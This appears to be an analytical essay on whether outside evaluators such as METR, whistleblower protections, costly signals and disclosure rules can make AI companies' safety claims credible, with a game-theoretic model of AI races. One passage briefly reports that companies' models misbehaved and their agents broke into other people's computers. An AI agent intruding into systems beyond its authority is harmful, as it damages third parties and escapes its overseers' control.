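Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

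METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the free model access METR gets from developers also supports its own research and engineering. Losing that access would therefore hurt METR. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side." Other testers said they now sometimes get days with a new model, when they used to get weeks.

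METR has been candid about the effect on its own work. In the pilot, it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its conclusions. These choices are defensible, but an organisation that needs to be invited back would also be likely to make them.

Suppose one company statement in five is misleading, and an evaluator with full access catches 80 percent of the misleading ones. If the evaluator then publishes a report without criticism, the chance that the statement is misleading falls from 20 percent to about 5 percent. If the evaluator drops half of its criticisms to protect its access, the same clean report still lowers the chance, but only to about 13 percent. Readers who don't know that the evaluator withholds criticism will therefore trust the statement too much.

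Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. But unlike a bank, which can't send its supervisors away, Anthropic could end METR's access at any time. Doing so would hurt its reputation somewhat, because it promised the access so publicly, but that is weaker protection than a law. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. If evaluators had a legal right of entry, they would no longer need to please companies, but they would need to stay on good terms with the officials who appointed them, which is a concern given the American testing centre's recent silence.

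Cotra, who works at METR, also suggests publishing the evidence so that outside scientists can judge the evaluator. If reports contain only verdicts, nobody can tell when a company has picked a friendly evaluator, whereas setting out the evidence and methods would expose a weak investigation. She concedes that commercial secrets and limited staff prevent full openness, and her own team's report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods without releasing its prompts or code. METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic's research fell further short of full openness.

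Even generous access may not let a second team repeat the work. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that reproducing a test can require the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. She added that good surrounding software can make a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who tests a model without that software could therefore, in good faith, understate how capable it is in daily use.

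### Insiders who speak up

Employees know things that an evaluator never thinks to ask about, so METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* recommends much stronger protection for whistleblowers. Without it, the public has little assurance that companies follow their own policies on unreleased models.

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

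These provisions cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which leaves out contractors and most engineers. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to act, so a conversation with a journalist or an evaluator isn't covered. A "catastrophic" risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of a billion dollars in damage. An employee who knew only that a company was describing its progress too modestly would struggle to call that a specific danger, though they might argue that the statement itself broke the law.

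Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. It would protect contractors too and cover reports to Congress. A worker who won a case could get the job back with double the lost pay. The bill would also cover a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, even where no other law forbids what the company is doing, which matters because much of what might alarm an AI employee is legal.

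On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, citing a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

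Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher can break a reasonable confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something it needs to know, and a company can enforce that rule more eagerly against people who cause it trouble. The messages would help settle the matter, but OpenAI presumably considers them confidential. If the dispute was about talking to METR, SB 53 would give the researchers little help, because evaluators are not on its list of protected recipients.

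Colleagues deciding whether to speak up mainly see that three people lost their jobs. If an employee would forfeit $3 million in shares on dismissal, and now thinks that raising a concern carries a 10 percent chance of being fired, speaking up has an expected cost of $300,000 and usually earns nothing. Financial regulators have addressed this problem by paying whistleblowers. The SEC gives them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million, so employees have a stronger financial incentive to report evidence that a company deceived its investors than evidence that it endangered the public.

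### Actions that are costly to fake

The economist Michael Spence showed in 1973 that an action can prove what words can't if honest people lose less by taking it than dishonest people do. Suppose a developer gains 2 if people believe that it takes danger seriously. If it pauses training, a sincere developer loses only 1, because it values the safety work it does in the meantime, while an insincere one loses 3. Only the sincere developer will pause, so people can believe a developer that does. But if something else reduces the loss to 1 for both, the insincere developer will pause too, and people can no longer tell them apart by whether they pause.

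Cotra notes that in September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. They did so after several incidents in which their models misbehaved. A company whose agents break into other people's computers has good engineering and legal reasons to stop and fix the problem, whatever it thinks about the future of humanity. Outsiders also couldn't measure how much either company slowed down.

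Anthropic lost sales by holding back Mythos, but a company might delay a model either because it fears the model or because it wants to keep it from competitors. Both reasons suggest that the company thinks the model is powerful, so a delay is better evidence about capability than about motive.

Spending $100 billion on data centres is weaker evidence that a company believes its own forecasts than it seems, because most of the money belongs to investors and lenders. A founder who owns 2 percent of the company bears 2 percent of the loss, and may have gained much fame from the spending. Hayne Leland and David Pyle argued in 1977 that a better sign is how much of their own wealth founders keep in the business. Data centres can also earn money from ordinary chatbots, so building them is stronger evidence of confidence in demand for AI than of a belief that transformative AI will arrive soon.

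Personal sacrifices are easier to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI later said it would not take shares back from former staff. He evidently believed what he said about the dangers of AI, though he could still have been mistaken.

Refusing to send a costly signal tells listeners less than sending one. In April 2024 Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a $1 million bet against Musk's forecast that AI would soon be smarter than any human, and Musk didn't take it. Because $1 million matters so little to someone as rich as Musk, his silence is only weak evidence that he doubted the forecast, just as accepting would have been only weak evidence that he believed it.

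Bond prices offer a check on AI companies' claims that no AI company controls. Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates would rise if people expected transformative AI soon, because people who expect to become much richer or to die have little reason to save. In a simple version of the argument, the real rate equals people's impatience plus expected growth plus the yearly risk of extinction. With impatience at 1 percent and growth at 2 percent, a 5 percent yearly risk of extinction would raise the rate from 3 percent to 8 percent. But government borrowing and the data centre boom also push rates up, and people who think they must own assets before AI takes their jobs may save more, which pushes rates down. The biggest limitation is that bond prices reflect only what lenders know, so steady rates don't rule out the possibility that a company has secret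 evidence that transformative AI is close.

### When disclosure does harm

Despite its apparent benefits, more disclosure could make a race to build powerful AI more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, makes this argument using a model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. The teams vary in ability and choose how careful to be. Care slows a team down, but a careless winner's AI may cause a disaster that ruins everyone. The researchers found that the danger rises with the number of teams and the hostility between them. To their surprise, it also rises as the teams learn more about their own abilities and each other's.

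A two-team version shows why. Each team's ability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2, and its care ranges from 0 to 1. A team's score is its ability minus its care. The team with the higher score wins, and the chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's care. Each team gains nothing if the other wins.

| What the teams know | How careful the winner is | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
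| Nothing, even about themselves | Fully careful | 0% |
| Their own ability | Half its ability | 33% |
| Both teams' abilities | As careful as its lead allows, up to 1 | 42% |

Teams that know nothing about either side's ability have little reason to cut corners, because chance differences in ability will probably decide the race. When both abilities are public, the weaker team will drop all its precautions if that gives it a chance of winning, so the stronger team can stay ahead only by keeping its level of precaution no higher than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of disaster is 90 percent.

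Most of the extra danger in this example comes from teams learning their own ability, which frontier developers already know. Publishing every team's ability raises the average risk further, from 33 to 42 percent, but the effect in a given case depends on how close the rival is. A team with an ability of 1.6 would choose care of 0.8 if it knew only its own ability. If it learns that its rival is at 0.4, it can be fully careful, and the risk falls from 20 percent to zero. If it learns that its rival is at 1.5, it reduces its care to 0.1, and the risk rises to 90 percent.

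Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager studied international technology races with a related model and also concluded that the effect of information depends on the circumstances. In late 2026, the leading American AI developers have similar abilities, so the relevant case is probably a close race, where publication looks worst. But the model leaves out the public, which might use the same information to demand precautions from everyone.

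The usual answer is for developers to report to a regulator in confidence. In its comments on the US government's AI plans, METR asked officials to prepare for mandatory reporting of large training runs and to measure how far the leading developers have automated their research. PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks* summarises a more detailed scheme, in which some information would go only to government bodies, outside researchers or trusted intermediaries. METR acknowledges there that a duty to report could discourage developers from looking for risks. A regulator would therefore have to require developers to run tests as well as report the results.

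Confidentiality is also harder to maintain than it sounds. If the regulator reassures a developer whenever its lead is large and otherwise says nothing, developers will soon work out that silence means the race is close, and will cut corners just as if they had seen the figures. In the model, the regulator does better by keeping the positions secret and requiring full care from both teams, in which case the abler team still wins and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

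This works only if the regulator can enforce its rules on every team in the race. An American agency can inspect OpenAI and Anthropic but not DeepSeek, and it reports to a government that has said it intends to win the race.
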